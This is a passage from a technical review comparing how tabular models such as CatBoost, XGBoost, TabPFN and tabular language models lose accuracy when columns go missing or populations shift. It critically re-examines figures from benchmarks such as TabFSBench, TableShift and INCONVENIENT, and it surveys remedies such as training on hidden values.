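| CatBoost | 2 / 1 / 4 / 5 / 5 | 2 / 4 / 3 / 6 / 17 | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 / 2 |
| XGBoost | 3 / 13 / 23 / 23 / 24 | 5 / 8 / 13 / 15 / 19 | 3 / 4 / 4 / 6 / 20 |
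| MLP | 13 / 9 / 7 / 6 / 8 | 15 / 14 / 11 / 7 / 7 | 9 / 10 / 10 / 10 / 5 |
| NODE | 22 / 23 / 20 / 16 / 14 | 22 / 23 / 23 / 22 / 12 | 17 / 16 / 16 / 17 / 14 |

ModernNCA fell from first to 22nd on two-class tables when a fifth of the columns were missing. This may be because it predicts from the labels of the nearest training rows. Filling a missing column with its mean changes a new row's distances to the training rows, so ModernNCA may use the labels of rows that have little in common with the new one. In a network that adds up weighted features, the same change causes an error in one term of the sum.

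TabR, another network that looks up similar training rows, also dropped on two-class tables, from fourth place to 14th, which fits this explanation. The regression results fit it less well, because both models still ranked high. ModernNCA was second at 40% and 60% removal, and TabR was first at 80%.

ModernNCA's large loss of accuracy probably also depends on the table. Removing any single column from the credit data lowered its accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points, from 0.717 to 0.693. On what appear to be the heart data, removing one categorical column lowered it from 0.880 to 0.849 on average, and removing a numerical or yes-or-no column raised it slightly. Most of the 16% average loss when 20% of columns are removed may therefore come from the other two tables, electricity and MiniBooNE, unless losing several columns together is much worse than losing one.

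### When CatBoost is a safe default

In regression, CatBoost ranked first with up to 60% of the columns removed and second at 80%. On two-class tables it ranked first at 20% and fourth or fifth from 40% to 80%. On tables with three or four classes it stayed in the top four up to 40%, then fell to 17th at 80%. CatBoost is therefore a reasonable choice for any of the three tasks if someone must pick one model without testing it on their own table and no more than about 40% of the columns are likely to disappear. Above 40%, it is still a good choice for regression and two-class problems, but several neural networks, including the MLP, kept more accuracy on tables with three or four classes.

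XGBoost and LightGBM kept up with CatBoost fairly well in regression until 60% of the columns were removed. But they fell behind it in binary classification, where XGBoost ranked 23rd and LightGBM 21st with 40% of the columns missing.

The shape of CatBoost's trees may be one reason. By default, CatBoost uses the same split across a whole level of a tree. If the column used at that level is missing, all rows go the same way, but later splits on other columns still work. In an ordinary tree, every later split in the unused branch is lost. This would explain the two-class results, but not those with more classes, where CatBoost lost as much as XGBoost.

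Built-in handling of missing values does not explain the results either. Cheng and colleagues included it for CatBoost and XGBoost in a comparison of imputation methods, apparently on the heart data. With five of the 11 columns missing, CatBoost's accuracy was 0.733 with its built-in method and 0.747 with mean imputation, while XGBoost's was 0.673 and 0.720. A rule such as "send missing values left" helps little when the training rows had few or no gaps from which the model could learn what a missing value means.

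The same data also show that the average over many tables can mislead. This table gives the accuracy after random removal, with means or most frequent values filled in:

| Columns removed, of 11 | CatBoost | TabPFN | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.848 |
| 1 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.843 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.848 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.775 | 0.820 | 0.821 |
| 6 | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.792 |
| 8 | 0.643 | 0.734 | 0.723 |

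CatBoost is the best of the three models on complete data, but TabPFN overtakes it when one column is missing, and the MLP overtakes it when two are missing. Much of the difference comes from the column most strongly correlated with the diagnosis. Without it, CatBoost drops from 0.879 to 0.663, while TabPFN drops only from 0.862 to 0.817. For most of the other ten columns, CatBoost loses less than two points. This fits the idea that boosting relies heavily on a few strong features. CatBoost with mean imputation is therefore a poor choice for a clinic that expects to lose that column, regardless of its average rank.

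### Are the tabular LLMs really more robust?

TabLLM and UniPredict have two possible advantages when columns are missing. Their input includes the column names, so they may be able to use what they learned in pretraining about a column's meaning. They can also work with a shorter text that leaves out the missing column. Cheng and colleagues consider both models promising and recommend further work on fine-tuning them.

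Shorter texts are a doubtful explanation for the tabular LLMs' lead, because the main comparison filled missing columns with the mean or mode. If it did this for the tabular LLMs too, their texts still listed every column, and each missing column had the same value in every row.

Llama3-8B also reads column names, but its average rank was only 12.2. On the credit data, its accuracy fell from 0.750 to 0.645 when the column with almost no correlation to the target (−0.003) was missing, and to 0.695 when the most strongly correlated column was missing. The loss apparently depended little on how informative the column was. Reading column names is therefore not enough to make a model robust, and any advantage of the tabular LLMs must come from how their developers trained them or from something in the test. Meta released Llama3-8B in April 2024, so these results may not apply to newer language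 models.

Results also differ greatly between tables. On the credit data, TabLLM and UniPredict lost little when columns were removed. But with every column present they scored 0.630 and 0.620, below the 0.695 that always giving the same answer apparently achieves, so a lender would have no reason to use either model.

#### Figures that do not fit together

For UniPredict on tables with three or four classes, the published gap or rank must be wrong, unless the losses were spread very unevenly over the four tables. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, by the same group, gives clean accuracies for several TabFSBench models, and its gaps for them match the benchmark's. On clean data, CatBoost ranked second with 0.837 and XGBoost fifth with 0.802, so UniPredict, which ranked fourth, must have been between them. A loss of 13.5% when 20% of columns are removed would lower its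 accuracy to about 0.72 at most. But UniPredict ranks second at that level of removal, ahead of CatBoost, which still had about 0.80.

The results at 100% removal are also hard to explain. UniPredict lost 17.6%, leaving an average accuracy of at least 0.63. If the rows are really empty, the model has to give the same answer for all of them. On Iris, which has three equally common species, a constant answer is right only a third of the time. To reach that average, constant answers on the other three tables would have to be right more than 70% of the time on average. The MLP's average accuracy was only about 0.46 on the same tables with the same columns removed.

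The label "100%" may not always mean that no column is left. In the comparison of imputation methods, the scores in the row marked 100% match those another table gives for 90%, where one of the 11 columns is still present. A remaining column could help UniPredict score higher than it would by always giving the same answer. However, the other models would have that column too, so it does not by itself explain why UniPredict did so much better.

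#### A wider table reverses the order

Cheng and colleagues also tested two tables with many more columns. Nomao has 118, which describe how similar two business listings are, and the task is to decide whether they refer to the same place. TabLLM started with an accuracy close to that of the trees and then fell far behind:

| Model | Complete table | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed | 80% removed |
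|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.960 | 0.955 |
| XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.933 |
| MLP | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| ModernNCA | 0.964 | 0.945 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.812 |
| TabLLM | 0.959 | 0.938 | 0.856 | 0.616 | 0.506 |

UniPredict and Llama3-8B could not be tested on this table because its rows were too long for their input. The columns in a table this wide probably overlap much more, which would help the tree-based models because other measures of similarity can replace a missing one.

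The trees' results may be overstated, though. At 100% removal they still scored between 0.874 and 0.892, while several networks ended at 0.713, which is probably the share of the more common class. A model with no information cannot beat that share, so either some columns remained or the figures contain an error.

The other wide table, madelon, is artificial, and only 20 of its 500 columns carry information about the target. Only the tree models learned much from it. CatBoost had an accuracy of 0.865 on complete data and 0.836 with half of the columns removed, while most networks were close to 0.5 even on complete data. SwitchTab, a network that ranked second on tables with three or four classes at 80% removal, scored 0.483 at every severity up to 90%. This table also has an implausible result, with CatBoost's accuracy rising from 0.547 at 90% removal to 0.841 at 100%.

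#### Answers from memory

A language model may also look robust on a public table because the table was in its pretraining data. Copies of the Iris data, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, are easy to find online with all 150 flowers and their species. The columns that remain are often enough to identify a row, so a model that had memorised the table could recall a flower's species from two or three measurements without having learned any general relation between petals and species. It would have no such advantage with a clinic's private records. The same concern applies to UniPredict, which was trained on many datasets, some of which may overlap with the benchmark.

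Memorization is unlikely to explain all of the results. The credit data have also been public for decades, yet the tabular LLMs did worse on them than a constant answer. Memorization also would not account for the figures at 100% removal, because with every column missing, a model has no information to match a flower to a memorized example.

One could separate memory from learning by repeating the test on tables published after the model's pretraining ended, or by changing every measurement slightly. A change of a millimetre should hardly affect a model that has learned how petal length relates to species, but it may greatly reduce the accuracy of one that has memorized exact rows. Renaming the columns to "A", "B" and "C" would show how much a model depends on their names, although it would interfere with both real knowledge and memory.

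Before TabFSBench, a 2024 paper by Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt, *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, dropped columns to compare TabuLa-8B, a language model for tables, with XGBoost. Cheng and colleagues consider that comparison too narrow because it involved only these two models. The results for CatBoost and XGBoost differ so much that a language model that beats XGBoost on incomplete rows may still do worse than other conventional models.

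### TabPFN v2

TabPFN v2, released in 2025, succeeds the foundation model in the tables above and can also do regression. In May 2025, *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* compared it with six other models on the 12 TabFSBench tables. The percentages are again relative gaps.

| Task | Clean score | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
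| Two classes (accuracy) | 0.852 | −4.3% | −12.7% | −21.7% | −29.6% |
| Three or four classes (accuracy) | 0.709 | −5.8% | −15.3% | −27.7% | −42.1% |
| Regression (RMSE) | 0.928 | +4.6% | +10.4% | +25.6% | +30.4% |

The results for tables with three or four classes are the only ones that support the paper's conclusion that TabPFN v2 is especially vulnerable to missing columns. On those tables, TabPFN v2 had the third-largest gap of the seven models when 40% to 80% of columns were removed. On two-class tables with 20% or 40% removed, only the MLP and CatBoost lost less. In regression, only the MLP lost less at any severity.

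The clean score of 0.709 is also surprising because it is the lowest of the seven models and below the MLP's 0.723, whereas the first TabPFN ranked above the MLP on the same tables. Table size may be the reason. The paper states a limit of 10,000 rows for TabPFN v2, and two of the four tables, eye_movements and jannis, exceed it. If TabPFN v2 saw only part of their training data, its results would reflect that limit more than the effect of missing columns.

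The regression scores after removal need particular caution, because the paper seems to have added relative gaps to clean scores as if they were differences in RMSE rather than percentages of it. On those scores, the MLP beats CatBoost when 20% or more of the columns are removed, which contradicts the TabFSBench ranking, where CatBoost leads up to 60%.

#### The random forest's rank

The paper also ranks the seven models on missing columns and puts the random forest first by a wide margin, with an average rank of 1.78. This does not follow from the scores. There are three tasks with six severities each, and ranking the seven models in each of these 18 rows gives different averages:

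| Model | Published rank | Rank calculated from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.78 | 5.1 |
| RealMLP (a tuned MLP) | 3.83 | 5.3 |
| CatBoost | 3.89 | 2.7 |
| MLP | 4.00 | 2.9 |
| TabPFN v2 | 4.06 | 4.1 |
| XGBoost | 4.89 | 4.1 |
| ModernNCA | 5.50 | 3.8 |

The random forest ranks third or lower in all 18 rows, so these ranks cannot average 1.78. Treating the gaps as percentages hardly changes the random forest's result. The discrepancy might come from a different ranking method or a mix-up between columns, but the published figures do not show which.

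The error affects the paper's overall conclusion. The paper averages ranks over four kinds of change, including new classes and changed distributions, and concludes that CatBoost and the random forest are the tree models that consistently outperform TabPFN v2. Even with the published rank, the random forest's overall average is 3.93, worse than TabPFN v2's 3.53. With the recalculated ranks, it is about 4.8, the worst of the seven. CatBoost remains the best, at about 3.1.

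### Foundation models with a compressed context

*End-to-End Compression for Tabular Foundation Models* (Zabërgja, Kamel and colleagues, 2026) uses TabFSBench to test whether making a foundation model faster also makes it more fragile. Its model, TACO, compresses the labelled training rows into a smaller set of artificial rows, between 1% and 16% of the original number, and predicts from those. The compressor and the predictor both use the TabPFN v2 architecture. Compression could make missing columns more harmful if it discarded the information that columns share, which helps a model predict when one of them is missing.

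One study removed one column at a time and compared five degrees of compression with an otherwise identical model that uses all the training rows. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the versions that kept 8% and 16% had average ranks similar to or better than that of the uncompressed model.

This is weak evidence that compression does no harm. Zabërgja and colleagues evaluated only classification, for which TabFSBench has eight tables. If each table counts once, their test detects a difference between two of the six models only when their average ranks differ by about 2.7 places, out of a possible five, so it could easily miss a moderate loss of robustness. The comparison also includes no boosted trees or language models, so it cannot show whether TACO would keep more accuracy than CatBoost when a column disappears.

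## Which models lose least when feature values or populations change?

No type of model does best under every change when all the columns are still present. Tuned boosted trees are hard to beat when a model is applied to another population, though recent foundation models can match them on many tables. The models differ more when values are corrupted, and all of them do badly when the training sample is distorted.

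### Fifteen moves to another population

The first large comparison, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), tests 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Each task divides a public dataset into groups by a characteristic such as region or type of insurance. The models train on some of the groups, and the test compares their accuracy on held-out rows from those groups with their accuracy on rows from the others. Each method had 100 tuning trials, which used only data from the training groups.

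The table gives the loss of the better of two tuned boosted-tree models, XGBoost and LightGBM.

| Task | What separates the populations | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct in a learning program (ASSISTments) | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity credit line (HELOC) | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Low college completion rate | Type of institution | 11.2 |
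| Death in intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.0 |
| Hospital readmission | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| High blood lead in children (Childhood Lead) | Poverty level | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 4.4 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | 3.4 |
| Voting in a presidential election (Voting) | Region | 2.6 |
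| Food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Unemployment | Education level | 1.3 |
| Income | Region | 1.3 |

The median loss is 5.1 points. Gardner and colleagues chose tasks on which well-tuned standard models were less accurate on the new population, so a typical move between populations may lower accuracy by less.

Clean and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods, which suggests that the model with the best clean score is a sensible place to start. However, this correlation pools tasks of very different difficulty. On an easy task, every model scores high on both test sets, which raises the correlation even if the model that does better on clean data often does worse after the shift.

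None of the other methods consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. These other methods included neural networks designed for tables and training procedures designed for robustness. Some of the robust procedures minimise the loss on the part of the training data where it is highest, while others search for relationships that hold in several training populations. On the ten tasks where all the methods could run, the robust procedures tended to have smaller gaps, but only because their clean accuracy was lower.

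Suppose a standard model scores 85% on clean data and 78% on shifted data, while a robust one scores 82% and 78%. The robust model's gap is 4 points rather than 7, but it is not more accurate on either test set. It could still have positive "effective robustness", meaning higher shifted accuracy than expected from its clean accuracy.

### How much of the gap comes from the class shares?

Class shares changed most in ASSISTments, HELOC, public health insurance and college completion. These four tasks also have the largest losses, which make up two thirds of the total in the table. Across all tasks and methods, the change in class shares had a correlation of about 0.7 with the gap. The change in class shares and clean accuracy together accounted for 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. Most of that variation is between tasks, though, so the remaining 1% can still include differences between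 models that matter to a user.

Part of this link is arithmetic, because accuracy depends on how common each class is. Suppose a lender's model is right about 90% of the borrowers who repay and 50% of those who don't. If 70% of borrowers repay, its accuracy is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$. If only 20% repay, it is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$. Accuracy falls by 20 points, although the model is as accurate on each group as before. Its ROC-AUC would stay the same, since it doesn't depend on how common the classes are.

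A large loss of accuracy may therefore be due more to the new population than to the model. Methods designed for label shift did not solve the problem either, and often lowered accuracy on both test sets.

### Covariate shift or concept shift?

Gardner and colleagues found no clear relationship between the gaps and their measures of covariate shift or concept shift. They still suggest that covariate shift may drive the losses that clean accuracy and class shares don't explain, because the models' predictions changed most where $p(\mathbf{x})$ changed most (a correlation of 0.99).

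The correlation is weak evidence because it would be high whether or not concept shift caused most of the errors. A fixed model's predictions depend only on the features. A pure concept shift leaves $p(\mathbf{x})$ unchanged, so the distribution of the predictions also stays the same, however many of them become wrong.

WhyShift, another benchmark from 2023, supports the opposite view. It separates each shift between real populations into a covariate part and a concept part. *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) reports that WhyShift found concept shift to be dominant in many real tables. That would help explain why such different methods had similar losses. A model can learn the relation between features and target very well from the old data, but those data don't show how the relation differs elsewhere. The difference may come from something the table doesn't record,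 like age in the earlier two-hospital example.

### Nine foundation models on three of the tables

TableShift predates most tabular foundation models. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine of these models, with default settings, on HELOC, Childhood Lead and Voting. Their ROC-AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, with the largest losses on Childhood Lead and the smallest on Voting.

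These losses in ROC-AUC cannot be compared directly with the 22.6 points of accuracy that boosted trees lost on HELOC. The main change in HELOC is in the class shares, which affects accuracy much more than ROC-AUC. This may also be why HELOC had the largest loss of the three tables in TableShift but only a middling one here. Loza and colleagues did not test boosted trees, so their results do not show whether foundation models are more robust.

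The HELOC gaps are also uncertain because the clean test set has only 278 rows. At a ROC-AUC of about 0.72, the standard error is at least 0.03, half the largest gap in the study. Loza and colleagues repeated each test with five random seeds, but this does not help much if the test rows stay the same. They also contradict themselves, writing that every model did worse on the shifted data of every table but later mentioning negative gaps, which would mean that some models improved.

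The models that did best on clean data, including several TabPFN versions, also tended to do best on shifted data. Mitra, a foundation model whose pretraining includes tables generated with tree ensembles, had the largest losses on HELOC and Childhood Lead. It accepts at most 10,000 training rows, so it could use only part of the training data for Childhood Lead and Voting. The study has no Voting results for TabFM and LimiX because those models needed too much computation.

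#### Does pretraining on real tables help?

Loza and colleagues grouped the models by their pretraining data. Four TabPFN versions and TabFM, which they counted as pretrained on real tables, had a mean gap of 0.019. TabICL, TabICLv2 and LimiX, which they counted as pretrained on synthetic tables, had a mean gap of 0.012. Mitra, the only model in the mixed group, had a mean gap of 0.015. They concluded that pretraining on real data does not make a model more robust.

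The grouping seems wrong. The same paper says elsewhere that TabFM learned from hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, says that that model's synthetic data generator closely follows the one for TabPFN-3. Unless some of the tested versions were also trained on real tables, the study mostly compares models that learned from different synthetic data, so it can't show whether real data would help.

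*Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (Perciballi, Fall and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because it tests two models of each kind. It describes TabPFN and TabICL as pretrained on synthetic tables, and TabDPT and ContextTab as pretrained on real ones. Neither pair was consistently more robust. TabPFN was usually more robust than the two real-data models, but TabICL's performance often fell about as much as ContextTab's.

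### New groups and later dates

A model often has to make predictions for a hospital that is missing from its training data, or for next year's customers. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) presents BeyondArena, a benchmark that covers both situations. A grouped split puts all rows from the same hospital, country or customer in either the training data or the test data. In a temporal split, the test rows are later than the training rows. Its other datasets have ordinary random splits.

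BeyondArena compares 11 models on 142 datasets using Elo scores, which summarise how often one model beats another on the same test data. The scores show which model predicts best after the change, which is often what a user wants to know. Unlike TableShift, BeyondArena does not measure how far each model falls from its clean score.

The foundation models trailed tuned trees and neural networks on both grouped and temporal data. But 57% of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and foundation models do poorly on tables that large. When Purucker and colleagues adjusted for size and other properties, temporal splits no longer significantly affected the foundation models' rank, but grouped splits still did.

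Clean scores can also be a poor guide to performance on new groups. Purucker and colleagues split the rows of two grouped datasets at random, so that the same groups appeared in training and test. The resulting model rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.49 and 0.60 with the rankings from the grouped splits, which means that about a quarter of the model pairs changed order in one dataset and a fifth in the other. These are only two examples, but they show that the trend in TableShift does not guarantee the right choice for a particular table.

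#### Are the foundation models at a disadvantage?

The test set-up may explain part of the foundation models' deficit on new groups. Purucker and colleagues tuned the trees and neural networks on validation data from held-out groups, which favours settings that work for unfamiliar groups, but ran the foundation models without tuning. For tables in which rows of the same group can have different targets, they also deleted the column that identifies the group, so the foundation models could not identify which context rows came from the same group.

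In September 2026, Prior Labs tested the effect of putting that column back. On grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5's Elo score rose from 1,240 to 1,288, moving it from sixth place to first. On the usual Elo scale, a 48-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons, so the improvement is modest, but the top models are close together. TabFM gained 20 points and the older TabPFN-3 gained 37.

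With the extra column, TabPFN-3.5 performed about as well as the best tuned models on grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows. When larger tables were included, tuned multilayer perceptrons still performed best. Prior Labs had also added synthetic tables to the pretraining in which the test rows come from a different group than the training rows. The report does not separate the effect of this change from the effects of the larger network and other improvements.

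These are the developer's own results, and some Prior Labs employees also co-wrote BeyondArena. Prior Labs gave the other models the group column too and found that it did not help them, but tried this only with their default versions. An independent test with tuned versions would make the comparison more convincing.

### When some values are corrupted

Perciballi and colleagues changed the feature values themselves, but only in the test rows. Each of their six tables describes the gut microbes of 54 to 344 people, and the task is to detect a disease such as cirrhosis or diabetes. Each column gives the share of one species, each row adds up to 1, and most entries are 0.

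One test, zero-imputation, replaced zeros with values that the same species had in other people, to imitate a more sensitive measurement that detects species the old one missed. The opposite test, sparsification, turned small values into zeros. The comparison included the four foundation models named above, a random forest and XGBoost.

Zero-imputation did the most harm. TabDPT's ROC-AUC dropped by up to 0.32, falling from 0.88 to about 0.56 on one cirrhosis table, which is not much better than guessing. TabICL and ContextTab also had many significant losses, while TabPFN and the two tree-based models were less affected.

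Sparsification did not hurt all four foundation models more than the random forest, although according to the abstract it hurt foundation models more in general. ContextTab lost up to 0.12 and TabICL up to 0.11, while TabPFN held up fairly well. TabDPT improved, by up to 0.20 on a table of women with and without diabetes, where it had a lot of room to improve because its clean ROC-AUC was 0.57, the lowest of the six models.

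Perciballi and colleagues think TabDPT did better because its pretraining data contained many zeros. Another possible explanation is compression. TabDPT accepts at most 100 features, so it has to compress the 381 species in this table first, and the compressed features may contain less noise when the table has more zeros.

#### Were the changed columns really uninformative?

Perciballi and colleagues tried to protect the informative species so that only irrelevant columns would change. They ranked the species and removed them from the top until a random forest had lost about 0.03 of its ROC-AUC, then counted the removed species as informative. But a forest could still predict almost as well from the remaining, unprotected species. In the obesity table, only one of 465 species was protected.

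The protected columns also changed, because each row still had to add up to 1. If the new values double a row's total, the program halves every share, including those of the protected species, so a species that made up 10% of a patient's microbes appears as 5%.

Some of the loss therefore came from damaged information rather than from the models' sensitivity to irrelevant changes. This does not explain why the models differed, since all six received the same rows. The results favour TabPFN, random forests and XGBoost when the pattern of zeros may change, at least for small microbiome tables.

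### Noise without a feature shift

Hu and Ghelichi (April 2026) reported in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* that TabPFN is highly robust to noise. They used artificial tables in which only two features determined the target. ROC-AUC stayed high when they added up to 510 random columns, added up to 128 columns related to those two features, or flipped up to 35% of the labels.

The extra columns were in both the training and test rows, so the features did not change between the two. The result shows that TabPFN can ignore useless columns, but not that it can handle a change in a useful one. Hu and Ghelichi leave tests on altered copies of a dataset to future work. They tested only TabPFN, and a tuned tree-based model might have done as well on such simple data.

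The test with flipped labels is closer to a shift. The test labels were probably correct, because if 35% of them had been wrong too, even a perfect model would have had a ROC-AUC of only about 0.65 with equally common classes. The relation between features and labels therefore differed between training and test. Flipping 35% of the labels at random turns a true risk $p$ into

$$0.65\,p + 0.35\,(1-p) = 0.35 + 0.3\,p$$

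A predicted risk of 0.9 becomes 0.62 and a predicted risk of 0.1 becomes 0.38. The patients stay in the same order, and each stays on the same side of 0.5. With enough training rows, a model can therefore keep its ROC-AUC and accuracy even though its probabilities are so far off that a doctor who treats only patients with a predicted risk above 0.7 would treat nobody.

### When the training sample is distorted

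INCONVENIENT, an October 2026 benchmark by Rezaeimanesh and colleagues, distorts the training sample and keeps the test population fixed, the reverse of the usual design. The setup imitates a study that recruits whoever is easiest to reach and then applies its model to everyone.

The program first fits a linear model to a representative training set. It then picks a feature and tries to make its weight larger, make it smaller or reverse its sign. It ranks the training rows by how strongly they push the weight in the desired direction, starts with the highest-ranked rows, and adds more until the weight has changed enough or no rows are left. To reverse the sign of oldpeak's weight in the heart data, for example, it would give the highest ranks to ill patients with a low value and healthy patients with a high one.

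The benchmark has 200 datasets and about 15,500 distorted samples. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest, a multilayer perceptron, TabPFN and a linear model on each sample. On average, the methods lost 0.18 to 0.24 in ROC-AUC for classification and 0.35 to 0.45 in $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a model explains, for regression.

These averages are higher than they would be for all distorted samples, because Rezaeimanesh and colleagues discarded those that caused a loss of less than 0.1. Sample size may also contribute, since a distorted sample can be as small as a tenth of the available training rows and the paper seems to compare it with the full set. Training on a random sample of the same size would show how much of the loss comes from having fewer rows.

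#### The effect of feature importance

The loss depended strongly on which feature the program distorted. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues studied this on 27 datasets that allowed every setting of the benchmark:

| Distorted feature | Loss of ROC-AUC | Loss of $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most strongly correlated with the target | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Among the most weakly correlated | below 0.04 | below 0.07 |

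Even for the most important features, these losses are only about half as large as the overall averages. Several are below 0.1, so this analysis probably includes mild distortions that the main results leave out. This analysis excludes the multilayer perceptron and logistic regression, which failed so badly in some cases that including them would have made the other results hard to see.

The distortions also affected features other than the chosen one. In classification, the weights of these other features changed by slightly more than their original size in the median case. The losses therefore can't be attributed to the chosen feature alone.

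No method stood out as robust. A model trained only on a distorted sample cannot detect the distortion, and tuning does not help because the validation rows come from the same sample. Outside knowledge might help. When Rezaeimanesh and colleagues showed the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 the distorted weights, it identified 37% of the five most changed features, compared with 17% for random guessing. They did not test whether a language model would also make better predictions.

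### Does a small loss mean that a model is robust?

Lower clean accuracy explains the robust training procedures' smaller gaps in TableShift, much as it explains NODE's small losses when columns were missing. But models with low clean scores can also lose a lot. In INCONVENIENT's regression tasks, ridge regression and the multilayer perceptron had the lowest clean $R^2$, at 0.52 and 0.47. They lost 0.43 and 0.39, which left both below 0.10.

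The results may differ because the data change after training in TableShift, whereas each model in INCONVENIENT learns from the distorted sample. Even a weak model can then pick up a false relationship and apply it to the test population.

As with missing columns, a large loss can be acceptable if the clean score is high enough, so the score after the change is a better basis for choosing a model than the size of the loss. On the microbiome table for inflammatory bowel disease, TabPFN had a clean ROC-AUC of 0.92 and XGBoost had 0.76, so TabPFN could have lost 0.15 and still been better at telling patients from healthy people, even if XGBoost had lost nothing.

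By that standard, tuned boosted trees are a good first choice for a new population, and a recent foundation model is worth testing beside them if the table has at most about 100,000 rows. For new hospitals or customers, a tuned multilayer perceptron is also worth testing, and the validation data should come from groups the model has not seen. If the training sample is unrepresentative, changing the model is unlikely to help much, and collecting better data is more important.

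## What reduces the loss?

When a column disappears, a remedy can recover only the avoidable part of the loss. In the earlier linear example, where both features have a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, losing $x_1$ raised the mean squared error (MSE) from 1.00 to 2.00. No method that predicts from $x_2$ alone can achieve an MSE below 1.36. Some remedies have to be in place before the model is deployed, while others can be applied once someone knows which column is missing.

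### Hiding values during training

The simplest precaution is to train the model on rows with missing values. The developer copies the training rows, deletes values or whole columns at random, fills the gaps the way the software will later, and trains on the result. The table shows the effect in the linear example, with plenty of training data and the mean filled in for $x_1$.

| Training rows | MSE, both features present | MSE, $x_1$ missing |
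|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $x_1$ hidden in 10% | 1.01 | 1.73 |
| $x_1$ hidden in 50% | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| $x_1$ hidden in 50%, with an indicator | 1.00 | 1.36 |

Without a missingness indicator, the model has to use the same weights for complete and incomplete rows. With $x_1$ hidden in half of the rows, those weights are 0.53 for $x_1$ and 1.59 for $x_2$, which are a little wrong for both kinds of row. An indicator lets the model give $x_2$ a weight of 1 when $x_1$ is present and 1.8 when it is not. Trees and neural networks can learn this rule from the indicator, but a linear model also needs a column with the product of the indicator and $x_2$, since the indicator alone only changes the constant.

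If missingness is related to the target, as in the earlier example of doctors who choose whom to test, the indicator also helps predict the target, but only while that relationship lasts. *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) recommends marking gaps with a separate value if missingness depends on the target and the same dependence holds when the model is in use.

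Hiding values at random produces some patterns of missing columns much more often than others. If a program hides each value in an 11-column table with a probability of 20%, about 2% of the rows will lack only one particular column, but just one row in 3,000 will lack only a particular set of four. If those four columns come from the same device, it makes more sense to hide them together.

#### MIRRAMS

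Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, add two terms to the usual training loss of a transformer. The network represents each missing value by a learned vector, which does the job of an indicator. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + 15\,\mathcal{L}_2 + 15\,\mathcal{L}_3$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ measures the error on the original training rows, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ measures the error on the same rows after the program hides about a fifth of their values. $\mathcal{L}_3$ penalises the network if its prediction for the row with hidden values differs from the class it predicts for the original row. This term applies only when the network gives that class a probability of at least 0.95.

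Lee and colleagues compared MIRRAMS with eight other methods on ten public tabular datasets, with 0%, 15% or 30% of the values missing in the training and test data. The table shows the average ROC-AUC when the chance that a value was missing depended on other recorded columns.

| Missing in training | Missing in test | MIRRAMS | CatBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.919 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
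| 0% | 30% | 0.876 | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| 15% | 0% | 0.901 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| 15% | 30% | 0.875 | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.871 | 0.856 | 0.862 |

MIRRAMS scores much higher than XGBoost when the training rows are complete but the test rows have missing values. XGBoost makes up most of that difference when 15% of its training values are missing, and its score on complete test rows falls by only 0.009. Much of MIRRAMS's advantage therefore seems to come from training on rows with missing values, which any model can do. A fairer comparison would give XGBoost extra training rows with hidden values too.

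Hiding values did not lower MIRRAMS's score on complete data. The full method scored 0.919, compared with 0.908 without $\mathcal{L}_2$ and 0.914 without $\mathcal{L}_3$, perhaps because hiding values discourages overfitting. Hiding too many values did lower the score in tests on three of the tables. All of these tests removed scattered values, so they do not show how well MIRRAMS works when an entire column is missing.

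#### ATLLM

*Fully Test-Time Adaptation for Feature Decrement in Tabular Data* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind TabFSBench, applies the same idea to a language model. Its method, ATLLM, adds copies of the training rows with some features removed to the training data, writes each row as a list of feature names and values, and fine-tunes Llama3-8B on these lists.

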